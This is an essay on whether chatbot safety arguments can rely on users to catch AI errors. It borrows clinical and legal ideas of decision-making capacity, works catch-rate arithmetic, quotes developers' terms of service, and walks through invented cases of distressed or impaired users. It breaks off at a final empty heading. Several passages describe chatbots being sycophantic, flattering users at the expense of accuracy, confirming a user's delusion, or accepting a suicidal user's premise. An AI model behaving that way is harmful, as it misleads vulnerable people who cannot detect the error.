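# Relying on users to catch AI errors when they are least able to

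## User oversight and decision-making capacity: the background

User oversight means that the person using an AI system notices its errors and either corrects them or refuses to act on them. A deployment safety argument is the reasoning, written down or not, that leads a developer or regulator to conclude that a chatbot is safe enough to release. It often includes a step like "users will check anything important". Doctors have long faced a similar problem, because they have to judge whether a patient is able to make a decision before they rely on the patient's consent. Clinicians call that ability decision-making capacity, and their ways of judging it can help examine the claim that users will check.

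### Who catches the error

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The chatbot makes an arithmetic error and gives three times the right dose, worded as confidently as a correct answer. Small print under the text box warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. Nobody at the company will read the exchange before the parent acts on it, so if anyone prevents the overdose, it will be the parent. This oversight chain has four steps: the parent has to doubt the answer, check it, find the error and change course.

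Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, uses the term "user-side human-in-the-loop" practice for the checking and correcting that people do on their own initiative, without any feature built to support it. Of the 153 mostly frequent chatbot users in Pyae's survey, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. However, this figure is self-reported, and the respondents were a favourable group, since more than half were aged 18 to 24 and three quarters came from computing or engineering.

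*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates system-side from user-side responses to AI errors. On the system side, developers can try to make wrong answers rarer. Disclaimers, labels and source links are user-side responses, which leave the answer as it was and are meant to change what the user does with it. A general disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so users cannot tell from it which answers to look up.

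In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does. They argue that this person can reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Unlike a company that relies on its users to catch errors, a hospital that appoints someone to oversee a diagnostic system can hire and train for these requirements. It can also provide good working conditions, which matters because poor ones can reduce attention and motivation, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out.

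The parent does well on two of the four conditions, because they are free to withhold the dose and they want the child to recover. Their knowledge and self-control are doubtful. They asked because they did not know the dose, and few people with a screaming child at three in the morning are in what Sterz and colleagues call their "right state of mind". The developer did not choose or train this overseer and does not know the circumstances in which they are asking. European law reflects a similar split between formal oversight and everyday chatbot use. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, while general-purpose chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are AI.

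### What clinicians mean by capacity

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treating them. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes consent as valid when a competent patient has received the appropriate information and is free to choose. A signature from a patient who cannot use the information does not authorise treatment, and a doctor who relies on it may face a claim for treating the patient without consent. Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996) explain in *Constructing Competence* that the medical notion of competence grew out of this body of law. It serves two competing purposes, preserving capable patients' right to decide for themselves and giving patients who cannot decide some protection from the results.

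Appelbaum opens with the case of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating below the knee, but she refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years has seen her grow more confused over the past year and thinks she is now depressed. Whether the hospital must respect her refusal depends on four abilities. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) identified these abilities in the legal standards for competence, and most of the 23 assessment instruments reviewed in *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) are still based on them. The questions below adapt Appelbaum's to this patient.

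| Ability | What the patient has to do | A question for the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp what the doctor has explained about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives | Can you tell me in your own words what is wrong with your foot? |
| Appreciation | Recognise that the information applies to her and her own situation | What do you believe will happen if you are not treated? |
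| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | What makes keeping the foot better than having the operation? |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision clearly, without constant reversals | Have you decided whether to follow the surgeon's recommendation? |

If she can do all four, Appelbaum would treat her as competent to refuse, although with her life at stake she would have to do them well.

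Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) describes an 88-year-old woman who lives alone and is in hospital after a fall. She insists on going home but cannot get out of bed without help. She may well understand everything the staff tell her about her options and still not see that she would come to harm. Similarly, a chatbot user can read the warning about mistakes, agree with it in general, and never consider that the dose on the screen might be wrong.

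Kupsch and colleagues cite critics who find the four abilities too intellectual and want assessors to consider emotions and values as well. The objection seems strongest for people in distress, since someone in despair could fluently answer questions about all four.

Overseeing a chatbot is also harder than consenting to treatment. The doctor is responsible for giving accurate information, so the patient only has to weigh it, whereas a chatbot user has to discover when the information is false. A person can therefore have full decision-making capacity and still be bad at catching a chatbot's errors.

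Strictly, a clinician judges capacity and a court determines competence, but Appelbaum uses the two terms interchangeably because neither doctors nor lawyers keep them apart. Pope's Merck Manual entry, *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, instead uses the terms clinical capacity and legal capacity. Adults keep their legal capacity until a judge declares otherwise, and a doctor who finds a patient clinically incapable often cannot override the patient's stated preference without going to court. Clinical capacity is the more useful idea for chatbots, since the parent in the kitchen is still as legally competent as ever.

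### The working rules

In England and Wales, under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. This list is close to the American one, but it adds memory and does not list appreciation separately. The government's 2007 *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* gives worked examples. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* warns that parts of the Code are now out of date. Where the Code and case law conflict, case law prevails.

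The law presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who claims that an adult cannot make a decision has to show that this is more likely than not. The Court of Protection reaffirmed the presumption in May 2025. Karim and Hurst note in *Presumption of capacity* that it holds even when a person refuses assessment or behaves in a challenging way.

The legal presumption that adults can decide for themselves determines who has to prove what, and it exists to stop other people from taking decisions away from someone. It is not evidence that a given user will spot a wrong dose, so it does not justify a developer in presuming that users can check an AI's answers. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, contains what looks like the opposite rule, that nobody can assume capacity for informed consent in adults whose decision-making is compromised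 by psychological or situational factors. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because the legal presumption limits when others may overrule a person, while the paper's rule is about what a company may assume about its users. The Act also requires that nobody treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to support them have failed.

Clinicians assess a person's capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe the test as "functional", meaning that it assesses how the person makes the decision. The Code gives the example of Walter, who has dementia and cannot always remember his great-grandchildren's names, but whose solicitor finds him capable of deciding to buy them savings bonds. Pope describes a patient who can consent to an intravenous line but perhaps not to a clinical trial. Appelbaum adds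 that in practice assessors apply a stricter standard as the stakes rise, though some commentators object to this sliding scale. By the same logic, a person who can oversee a chatbot's recipes may be unable to oversee its medical advice.

In 2019 an English judge, Mr Justice Cobb, applied the approach to the internet. He listed what people must be able to understand before they have capacity to use the internet and social media, for instance that strangers online may lie about who they are. *Capacity, social media and the internet*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, records that he deliberately left out the risk of psychological harm, because many capable users never consider it or do not care. That is fair to disabled people, who should not have to pass a test that many other people would fail. But it also means that passing is weak evidence that someone is safe online, since people who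 pass may still overlook that risk.

Capacity fluctuates, so Appelbaum advises evaluating a patient twice, at different times, where possible, before concluding that the patient lacks it. The Code lists severe pain, medication, acute illness, and distress after a death or shock among the temporary causes of impaired capacity.

An unwise choice does not prove incapacity. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, people who have the necessary ability may still make irrational or eccentric decisions. Agreement does not prove capacity either, though people forget this more easily. In focus groups for *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* (Usher and Stapleton, 2022), 52 occupational therapists in Ireland said that staff generally assumed capacity in older people who went along with the care plan and questioned it in those who objected. A user who accepts a chatbot's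 wrong answer is like the patient who goes along, because nothing about the exchange prompts a second look.

A psychiatric diagnosis does not establish that someone lacks decision-making capacity. Appelbaum reports that roughly half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one of the four abilities, as do 20 to 25% of patients admitted with depression. Milder depression, treated outside hospital, may not affect capacity. A developer who barred everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would exclude many people who can decide well, and would miss people with undiagnosed impairments, which even doctors often fail to recognise face to face.

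### Distressed, impaired and inexperienced users

Distressed users are people in acute emotional crisis, such as someone newly bereaved or someone thinking about suicide. They may have no illness and may have been excellent at checking information a week earlier. Appelbaum notes that fear or anxiety can interfere with a patient's ability to take in and process information, and recommends bringing in a trusted confidant, which may be enough to restore competent judgment. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, also lists reducing distress as a way to support a person's capacity. A person using a chatbot alone has no confidant present unless someone arranges for one.

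Impaired users are people whose thinking is affected by illness, disability or intoxication. The Code's examples include dementia, significant learning disabilities, concussion and the symptoms of alcohol or drug use, so some of these users are impaired only briefly. For those with lasting disabilities, the modern preference is for supported decision-making, in which trusted people help the person decide and no guardian takes over. Pope notes that many American states now recognise formal agreements for this kind of support.

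Inexperienced users have the ability to check a chatbot's answers but lack the knowledge or practice. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a source, or where to find a reliable dosing table. They do not lack capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies only where an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes the inability to decide. Barstow and colleagues describe a similar problem in clinical practice, "pseudo-incapacity", in which medical jargon makes a capable patient look incapable until someone rewords the explanation. The remedy is better information, and under the Code, an assessor who doubts a person's capacity should first ask whether the person has all the information they need. But an inexperienced user's most convenient source of information is the chatbot that made the mistake.

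One person can belong to more than one group, as the parent with the feverish child probably does. Separating the groups is still useful because they need different kinds of help. For example, teaching users how chatbots fail could help inexperienced users a lot but drunk users very little.

Several researchers suspect that users' ability to check AI output is weakest where they need it most. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that informed consent to therapy chatbots presupposes users who can weigh the tool's limits, and that this ability is diminished in the people most likely to turn to one. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, participants often regarded the responsibility for checking as their own. The study concludes that society cannot expect people who need such help to judge reliably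 when a chatbot is enough. These claims rest more on argument than on measurement.

A high average catch rate can hide serious harm to the users least able to notice errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers. Calm users receive 900 of them and catch 80%, meaning that they notice the error and do not act on it. Users in crisis receive the other 100 and catch 20%. The overall catch rate is then 74%. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm to someone in crisis, users have prevented less than half of the possible harm. A safety argument based on the average user would not account for this. The question is therefore whether people become less able to oversee an AI system at the times when its errors would harm them most.

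## Finding where a safety argument depends on the user

Developers seldom say publicly that they released a system because users will catch its errors, so anyone judging a deployment safety argument usually has to infer that step from what the company tells its users to do. Those instructions are in the notice beside the text box, the terms of service, the requests for users to approve actions by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as buying or booking), and the text next to the button for reporting a bad answer.

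### What developers tell their users

The shortest instruction is ChatGPT's notice, which Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The user has to decide what counts as important. A parent asking about a dose would probably know to check the answer, but someone asking which cleaning products they can mix may not realise that a wrong answer could be dangerous.

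Terms of service turn this advice into a duty. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" and accept that they use it at their "sole risk". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is stricter. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". Read literally, this applies even to recipes and synonyms, and hardly anyone can be complying with it. On a help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic more realistically tells users to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice". Microsoft (2025) tells users of its Copilot chatbot to check its output before acting on it, and not to rely on it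 for important advice. In the same terms, Microsoft describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", though it has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

Some of the users expected to catch AI errors are children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but OpenAI allows users as young as 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* asks teenagers to double-check claims and read the linked sources themselves.

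The companies also say that the errors users are supposed to catch are hard to see. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotations and studies. Anthropic warns that wrong answers may seem accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity".

When another business builds a product on one of these models, the duty to check the output passes to that business and then to its users. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the business customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. Anthropic's commercial terms, in a 2025 copy from the reseller Carahsoft, require customers to notify their own users that they should check factual claims independently. If a pharmacy chain uses such a model in the chat window on its website, the developer relies on the pharmacy to check, and the pharmacy relies on the shopper, who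 has nobody else to rely on. A reviewer who reads only one company's documents could easily conclude that somebody else is checking.

With agents, the user has to supervise actions as well as answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, tells users, "Supervise Gemini's web browsing and tasks closely and interrupt if needed", and warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data unexpectedly. When Gemini operates apps on an Android phone, Google tells the user that "You're responsible for what it does on your behalf". Microsoft likewise makes users solely responsible for what Copilot does at their request.

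The advantage of approval prompts over notices is that the action waits for the user. Before Gemini makes a phone call for someone, for example, that person must review and agree to the information it plans to share. But Google also lets users choose how often Gemini prompts them, with options from "Allow once" to "Always allow". A user who picks "Always allow" gives approval once for actions that Gemini will take later, in circumstances nobody has thought about yet. Clinicians avoid this problem by assessing a patient's capacity for one decision at one time.

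Report buttons make a user's safety depend on other users too. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* asks users to flag "unsafe or incorrect replies", saying that their feedback improves safety for everyone. Mistral's help page *Can I trust the model's output?* makes a similar request. If the company learns of an error this way, later users are relying on an earlier user to have noticed it, and a parent who never suspects that the dose is wrong won't report it.

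None of this proves that a developer's own safety argument depends on its users. Lawyers write terms of service to limit liability, and they would probably write much the same terms for a far more reliable product. As far as the law allows, Anthropic caps its total liability to a user at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, and OpenAI has a similar cap. These terms may not even limit liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

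A duty also can't make users more careful if they never read it. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the providers consistently made users responsible for correctness. In most of the documents, the providers assumed human oversight, but the products rarely showed users these obligations, so a programmer might see them only when opening an account. Treude thinks this arrangement is coherent when a person supervises closely but becomes increasingly strained as agents make larger changes on their own.

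### The argument written out as premises

Put together, the instructions suggest an argument like this:

1. The model gives wrong answers at some rate.
2. Users notice the wrong answers.
3. Users who notice can correct the answer or refuse to act on it.
4. So the harm that remains is acceptable.

A developer can support the first premise with test results. The second and third are claims about people, and the terms of service contain no evidence for them, since telling users that they "must evaluate" an answer does not show that they do. The conclusion also depends on how much harm is acceptable and who suffers it, which the premises leave out.

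Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, came close to stating the argument in 2025. According to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, he said OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT was provably more reliable than human experts in every domain. OpenAI put the error rate of GPT-5, its model at the time, at about 10%. Turley recommended using ChatGPT as a "second opinion", which is sensible advice for people who already have a first opinion, but the parent at three in the morning doesn't have one.

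Phrases like "second opinion", "decision support" and "human in the loop" are worth looking for because they imply that a competent person makes the real decision. "For informational purposes only", which is how Google describes Gemini's output, implies the same. Instructions not to use a chatbot for medical advice are also worth looking for. With these, the developer assumes that users will not rely on the answer, instead of assuming that they will check it, and so still depends on the user's restraint.

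A reviewer can test a safety argument by striking out every sentence in which a user notices, checks, supervises or reports something. The conclusion may still follow if, for example, software blocks excessive doses before they reach the screen or a pharmacist reads each answer first. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on user oversight, and the reviewer should ask what share of errors users catch.

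### The oversight chain

The claim that "users notice and correct errors" covers several steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review of research on chatbots that people use through an organisation such as an airline or a hospital, distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance, and between trying to verify and succeeding. The four steps of the oversight chain come from these distinctions, and users can fail at any of them. The parent might feel uneasy about the dose but not look it up, or look it up in a table for a different strength of syrup. They might also find the right dose and still trust the chatbot because it sounded sure.

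The catch rate is the product of the four probabilities:

catch rate = P(doubt) × P(check, given doubt) × P(find the error, given a check) × P(change course, given the error found)

Each probability counts only the people who completed the step before. Here are invented figures for two kinds of user who have each received a wrong answer:

| Step | Calm, experienced user | Frightened parent |
|---|---|---|
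| Doubts the answer | 95% | 40% |
| Checks it, having doubted it | 95% | 50% |
| Finds the error, having checked | 93% | 60% |
| Changes course, having found the error | 95% | 85% |
| **Catch rate** | **80%** | **10%** |

The calm user is very good at every step and still misses one error in five, while the parent has some chance of succeeding at each step but acts on nine errors in ten. If a perfect warning made every parent doubt every answer, their catch rate would rise only to about 26%, because the other three steps would be as hard as before. Even that estimate is generous, since people who doubt an answer only because of a warning may check it less carefully than people who were already suspicious. Real warnings are far from perfect, and the evidence in the review that general warnings change what users do is weak and mixed.

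According to the review, users may doubt an answer because something in it looks wrong, or because they know that chatbots often get this kind of content wrong. The parent could hardly spot a wrong dose, because someone who knew roughly what it should be would not have needed to ask. The parent would therefore have to know where chatbots tend to fail, which an inexperienced user does not. The company's advertising may also reduce doubt, since an organisation that posts a disclaimer often promotes the same system as reliable.

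The formula leaves out users who avoid harm by distrusting an answer and rejecting it without finding the error. If many people do this, a developer could reasonably count the harm they avoid. The developer would then also have to count the harm done when the same distrust leads people to reject correct answers, as when a parent ignores a correct dose and the child's fever goes untreated.

Few studies measure the steps separately. Of the 18 studies the review tabulates, nearly all measure reliance, six look at verification and only two look at scepticism. If a study reports only that 60% of users acted on a wrong answer, a developer cannot tell which step failed or what to fix. Links to sources, for example, may help users who want to check an answer but do little for those who never doubted it. In surveys like Pyae's, users who say they double-check are describing roughly the first two steps,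 and their answers do not show whether the checks worked.

### Why the average user is the wrong user

A developer might estimate how often errors get past users by multiplying the AI's average error rate on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by the average share of errors that volunteers missed in a study. This estimate is right only if the two rates are uncorrelated across users.

Suppose a user receives wrong answers at rate e and catches a share c of them. The share of that user's answers that are both wrong and uncaught is e(1 − c). Averaged over all users, this is:

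E[e(1 − c)] = E[e](1 − E[c]) − Cov(e, c)

E means the average over users, and Cov(e, c) is the covariance, which measures whether the two rates rise and fall together. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, which gives E[ec] = E[e]E[c] + Cov(e, c). If the people who receive more errors also catch a smaller share of them, the covariance is negative. Subtracting it makes the true figure higher than the estimate for the average user.

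An invented example shows the size of the effect. It assumes that everyone asks the same number of questions. If they don't, the averages should give more weight to people who ask more.

| Group | Share of users | Answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Answers wrong and uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 99% | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Small group | 1% | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The average error rate is 1.09% and the average catch rate is 79.3%, so the developer estimates that 1.09% × 20.7%, or 0.226%, of answers contain an uncaught error. The true figure is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 9%, or 0.288%. The small group makes up 1% of users but receives 31% of the uncaught errors, and each member's risk is 45 times that of any other user.

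The true total is about 28% higher than the estimate, and a developer could fairly argue that this would not change the decision to release. The developer could also calculate the catch rate over all errors instead of averaging it over users, which gives 73.6% and the correct total. But neither total shows that a member of the small group acts on a wrong answer about once in every 11 questions, while everyone else does so once in 500.

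Whether the covariance is negative depends on the product. In its guide for teenagers, OpenAI says that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, or when the details are very complex or specific. A distressed or confused person may well write an ambiguous question, and so receive more errors when they are less able to catch them. But a tax lawyer who asks very specific questions may also receive more errors than most people and catch nearly all of them. If a product has enough users like the lawyer, the covariance will be positive and the average-user estimate will be too pessimistic. A developer can find out only by measuring both rates on the same people, in the situations where they actually use the product.

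Uncaught errors also differ in how much harm they do. If s is the severity of an uncaught error for a particular user, the average harm per answer is E[e(1 − c)s]. Suppose an uncaught error does ten times as much harm to someone in the small group, perhaps because they are asking about an overdose rather than a recipe. Their share of the total harm then rises from 31% to 82%, and an estimate that multiplies the three averages is too low by a factor of about 4.5. Assessing the average user instead of the actual users could therefore easily change whether the product looks safe.

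### The case for relying on users

There is still a good case for user oversight. Most of what people ask a chatbot is not dangerous, and many errors are easy to notice. Faulty code often fails to run, and the person who asked for a birthday poem can see whether it rhymes. A notice costs almost nothing and covers every topic. Human review of every answer would make the product slow and expensive, and would expose private conversations to strangers. Users also know things that the developer cannot, like the child's weight or what medicine the child had an hour ago.

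Relying on users also treats them as adults, as libraries do when they lend medical textbooks without testing the reader first. A developer that refused to answer anything a confused person might misuse would withhold useful information from millions of people who are not confused, including disabled people, who have too often had others decide what is good for them.

Much of this is right, and for recipes and poems it is probably enough. The argument from respect is weaker for errors that users cannot see. Others should generally respect an adult's choice to take a treatment they know is risky, but the parent giving three times the right dose does not know it and so has not chosen it. The argument from cost has a similar weakness, since checking costs the developer little mainly because the user does it. Someone who followed Anthropic's terms exactly would have to look up every answer elsewhere,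 and would have little reason to ask Claude.

A developer can keep the defence by narrowing it. The claim that users will catch errors in recipes, because they can see and taste the result, is testable and may well be true. The broader claim that users will check anything important also covers paracetamol doses, and evidence about recipes does not show that users will catch errors in those.

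## What a user must be able to do to oversee a chatbot

Even the narrow claim that users will catch wrong doses leaves open what they must be able to do to catch one. The four abilities that clinicians assess can serve as a list, with some rewording, because a chatbot's user has to check the information as well as decide what to do with it.

| Ability | What the user has to do | Step in the oversight chain | A question that would test it |
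|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Know that chatbots give wrong answers, which can look just like right ones | Doubt | Can this chatbot be wrong about medicines? |
| Appreciation | Believe that this answer, about one's own situation, may be wrong | Doubt | Could the dose it just gave you be wrong? |
| Reasoning | Weigh the answer against evidence from somewhere else | Check, and find the error | The packet gives a lower dose. Which would you follow, and why? |
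| Expressing a choice | Stop, refuse the advice or get help | Change course | What will you do now? |

The abilities and the steps don't match one to one. Doubt requires both understanding and appreciation, so a user with only one of them won't get past the first step. Finding the error requires either knowledge of the subject or a source that has it, and neither is on the clinicians' list. Changing course demands more of a user than expressing a choice demands of a patient. A patient who says no can leave it to the hospital to stop, but the parent holding the syringe has to be the one who stops.

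To doubt a chatbot, a user must absorb information about its mistakes and apply it to their own life. In everyday English, "understand" covers both abilities. *Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) separates them and advises people who assess capacity to use "understand" only for absorbing information. The same distinction would help anyone reading a safety argument, since users who tick a box to confirm they understand that the chatbot makes mistakes may only have absorbed the warning.

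### What judges look for

Judges have to explain why a particular person can or cannot make a decision, and their explanations are a good check on the list of four. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analysed 131 judgments, nearly all from the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about mental capacity in England and Wales. They were all the judgments published by September 2018 that gave such reasons about an adult, except three that relied only on the person's openness to undue influence. The paper sorted 1,416 passages into nine kinds of reason. The right-hand column below adapts each kind to a chatbot user.

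| What the person can or cannot do | Share of passages | How a chatbot user might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciate (apply information to oneself) | 41% | Agrees that chatbots err but trusts this answer |
| Grasp information or concepts | 20% | Does not take in what the warning means |
| Reason | 15% | Sees a different dose on the packet and cannot weigh the two |
| Remember | 14% | Forgets the warning, or the result of a check |
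| Imagine or think abstractly | 8% | Cannot picture any answer except the one on the screen |
| Value or care | 4% | Knows the answer may be wrong and does not mind |
| Give coherent reasons | 4% | Hardly matters |
| Express a stable preference | 2% | Rejects the advice, then asks again and follows it |
| Think the decision through without acting on impulse | 2% | Acts before checking |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about a tenth of the passages fitted more than one kind.

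Eight of the nine abilities matter for checking a machine. The exception is giving coherent reasons, because a user who rejects a wrong dose on a hunch still avoids the harm. Appreciation matters most, although the drafters of the Mental Capacity Act deliberately left the word out. Problems with appreciation were the most common reason for finding incapacity in almost every diagnostic group, and in intellectual disability they tied with problems grasping information. If chatbot users are similar, general warnings address the wrong ability, because they supply a fact that most people can already grasp.

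Chatbot users may not be similar to the people in these court cases. Published cases are hard ones, the decisions were mostly about treatment, care and where to live, and a single judgment could supply as many as 83 passages. Impulsiveness in particular could be much more common among chatbot users than in court. Kane and colleagues point out that it may show only in real situations, when something in the setting stops a person from using what they know. A judge who meets the person months later in a quiet room would probably miss it.

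The researchers also dropped a tenth kind of reason, vulnerability to influence from other people, because its relation to the law on undue influence was complicated. This may be one of the most important kinds for chatbot users, because the chatbot itself can influence them. Models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A person could have all nine abilities in a calm interview and still give in to a chatbot after an hour of flattery.

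### Why loss of insight prevents doubt

Psychiatrists call a patient's awareness of their own illness "insight". *Insight and equality* defines it as how aware people are that they may have a condition and of its effects, and how willing or able they are to reflect on this.

Losing insight can disable the first step of the oversight chain in two ways. First, people normally adjust how much they check to their condition. Someone who knows they are feverish may leave the tax return until tomorrow, but someone who doesn't know they are ill has no reason to take extra care. Second, illness can cause the belief that the user brings to the chatbot. If a woman is certain that her colleagues are following her and the chatbot agrees, she cannot doubt the answer without doubting herself, and her illness has removed her reasons to do so.

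A related idea, cognitive insight, is closer to what oversight requires. The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, a questionnaire, measures self-certainty and self-reflectiveness, which is willingness to accept that one may be wrong and to listen to others. One self-certainty item, quoted in *Can cognitive insight predict symptom remission in a first episode psychosis cohort?*, is "I know better than anyone else what my problems are". According to *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, high self-certainty and low self-reflectiveness seem to go with poor insight into illness in people with schizophrenia.

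However, the scale counts openness to outside feedback as healthy. When the feedback comes from a chatbot that is wrong, that openness leads the user to accept the error. Someone could therefore score well on the scale and still oversee a chatbot badly. A test of oversight would have to measure separately how readily people doubt themselves and how readily they doubt the chatbot.

Poor insight doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity either. Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020), in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, searched 412 judgments and found 53 that discussed a person's insight. None defined the term. Judges and expert witnesses used it for at least five different failures: failing to accept a diagnosis, understand a condition, recognise risks, recognise a need for care, or see the value of treatment. In one case, the judge found that a woman known as JB had the capacity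 to decide whether to have her leg amputated, even though she had schizophrenia and did not believe that she had a mental illness. NICE now tells practitioners that capacity and insight are distinct, and that they should record what they mean by insight and how it affects the decision.

The link between insight and competence is strongest in psychosis. One review summarised in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* found that psychotic patients with poor insight very probably lack competence, while those with adequate insight generally have it. Among other psychiatric patients, a substantial number with adequate insight still lacked competence. A depressed user may know that they are depressed and still hold the beliefs it causes. JB, who denied her schizophrenia, might well have caught a chatbot's mistake about a train time. A developer should expect loss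 of insight to do the most damage when the conversation is about the illness or beliefs that come from it.

### Six hard cases

The six users below are invented. They would all miss errors, but the chain breaks in different places, so they need different help.

A man believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water. He agrees that chatbots make mistakes, but he thinks this one has been chosen to tell him the truth. He understands the warning but doesn't appreciate that it applies to him, so he doesn't doubt what the chatbot says. Repeating the warning would achieve nothing. A chatbot that doesn't confirm the belief could help, as could contact with a person he trusts. He may still be able to check the chatbot's answers on other subjects, such as bus times, as well as anyone. *Unreasonable reasons* (Banner, 2012) describes the case of *Re C*, in which a patient with schizophrenia believed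 he was a world-famous doctor and refused to have a gangrenous limb amputated. The court found him competent to refuse because the delusion did not affect that decision.

A woman in a manic episode asks a chatbot at four in the morning to plan a business, and by five she has a plan, a logo and a resignation letter. She doesn't doubt the plan because it feels brilliant, and if she did, she would hardly have the patience to check it. In a 2016 case that Gurbai and colleagues quote, doctors similarly said that a pregnant woman with manic symptoms had no insight into her condition and could not concentrate long enough to take in the information she needed. Labour would also have forced her to decide at short notice, but a resignation letter can wait. The remedy here is to delay sending it, because the abilities to doubt and check a plan tend to return. Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla and colleagues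 (2020), in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, reviewed 30 studies and found that psychiatric patients' capacity to decide about treatment improved between admission to hospital and discharge.

The case of a suicidal user is harder to recognise because the reasoning may be faultless. Suppose he tells the chatbot that his life cannot get better and asks whether it follows that there is no point in waiting. If the chatbot accepts the premise, the reasoning that follows may have no flaw for him to find, because the error is in the premise. Several articles reviewed in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* identify the problem as one of appreciation, meaning that depressed patients can repeat the medical facts without applying them to their own lives. In *Depression Accompanied by Hopelessness Is Associated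 with More Negative Future Thinking*, people had a minute to name good or bad things that might happen to them over a given period. Depressed people named as many bad events as others did, but fewer good ones. Telling this man to weigh the answer against other evidence would therefore be of little use, because he can't call to mind the evidence he needs.

A user may also not care whether the answer is wrong. Banner discusses a woman with chronic depression who needs surgery for an ovarian tumour. She can discuss her options, but she refuses surgery because she is ambivalent about whether she lives. In another case Banner cites, a woman with depression and a personality disorder analysed her own refusal to eat so clearly that the judge doubted she had made a true choice. Developers should not take a suicidal user's fluency as a sign that he is overseeing the conversation. The chatbot should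 question the premise and help him reach another person quickly.

With dementia, the timing of a warning matters. Kim and colleagues describe a person who can repeat information in their own words but forgets it a minute or two later. Such a user might read the notice about mistakes, explain it correctly to a visitor, and not remember it when the chatbot gives a wrong dose. This is again a failure to doubt. A reminder inside the answer could correct it, though it couldn't for the man with the delusion. Reminders still have limits. In the judgments Kane and colleagues analysed, memory came up in 30% of the passages about people with dementia, and appreciation in 41%. Many of these users would also need someone beside them, as in supported decision-making.

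A drunk pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a painkiller knows how to check the answer but may not manage it while drunk. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan (2023) draw on a distinction from philosophy between general and specific abilities. A golfer in a small office has the general ability to play golf but not the specific ability to play there. Tiredness, distraction and lack of time can weaken a specific ability without affecting the general one, and alcohol presumably does the same. The pharmacist might take the tablets before looking anything up, or might misread the label. If the question can wait until morning, waiting is enough. Otherwise, the answer has to be safe for someone who won't check it, or someone sober has to help.

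The last user is a healthy, sober accountant who has just started taking blood-pressure tablets and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with them. She knows that chatbots make mistakes and suspects that this answer might be wrong. No clinician would question her capacity, but she still fails at the third step because she doesn't know which source to trust or how the leaflet's phrase about "renal function" applies to her. Making her more suspicious would still leave her guessing, so she needs a pharmacist's phone number or a reliable page in plain language.

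Of these six, a better warning would help only the person with dementia, and only if it came at the right moment. A developer who enlarges the notice after every missed error is assuming that users miss errors because they weren't warned.

### How much ability is enough

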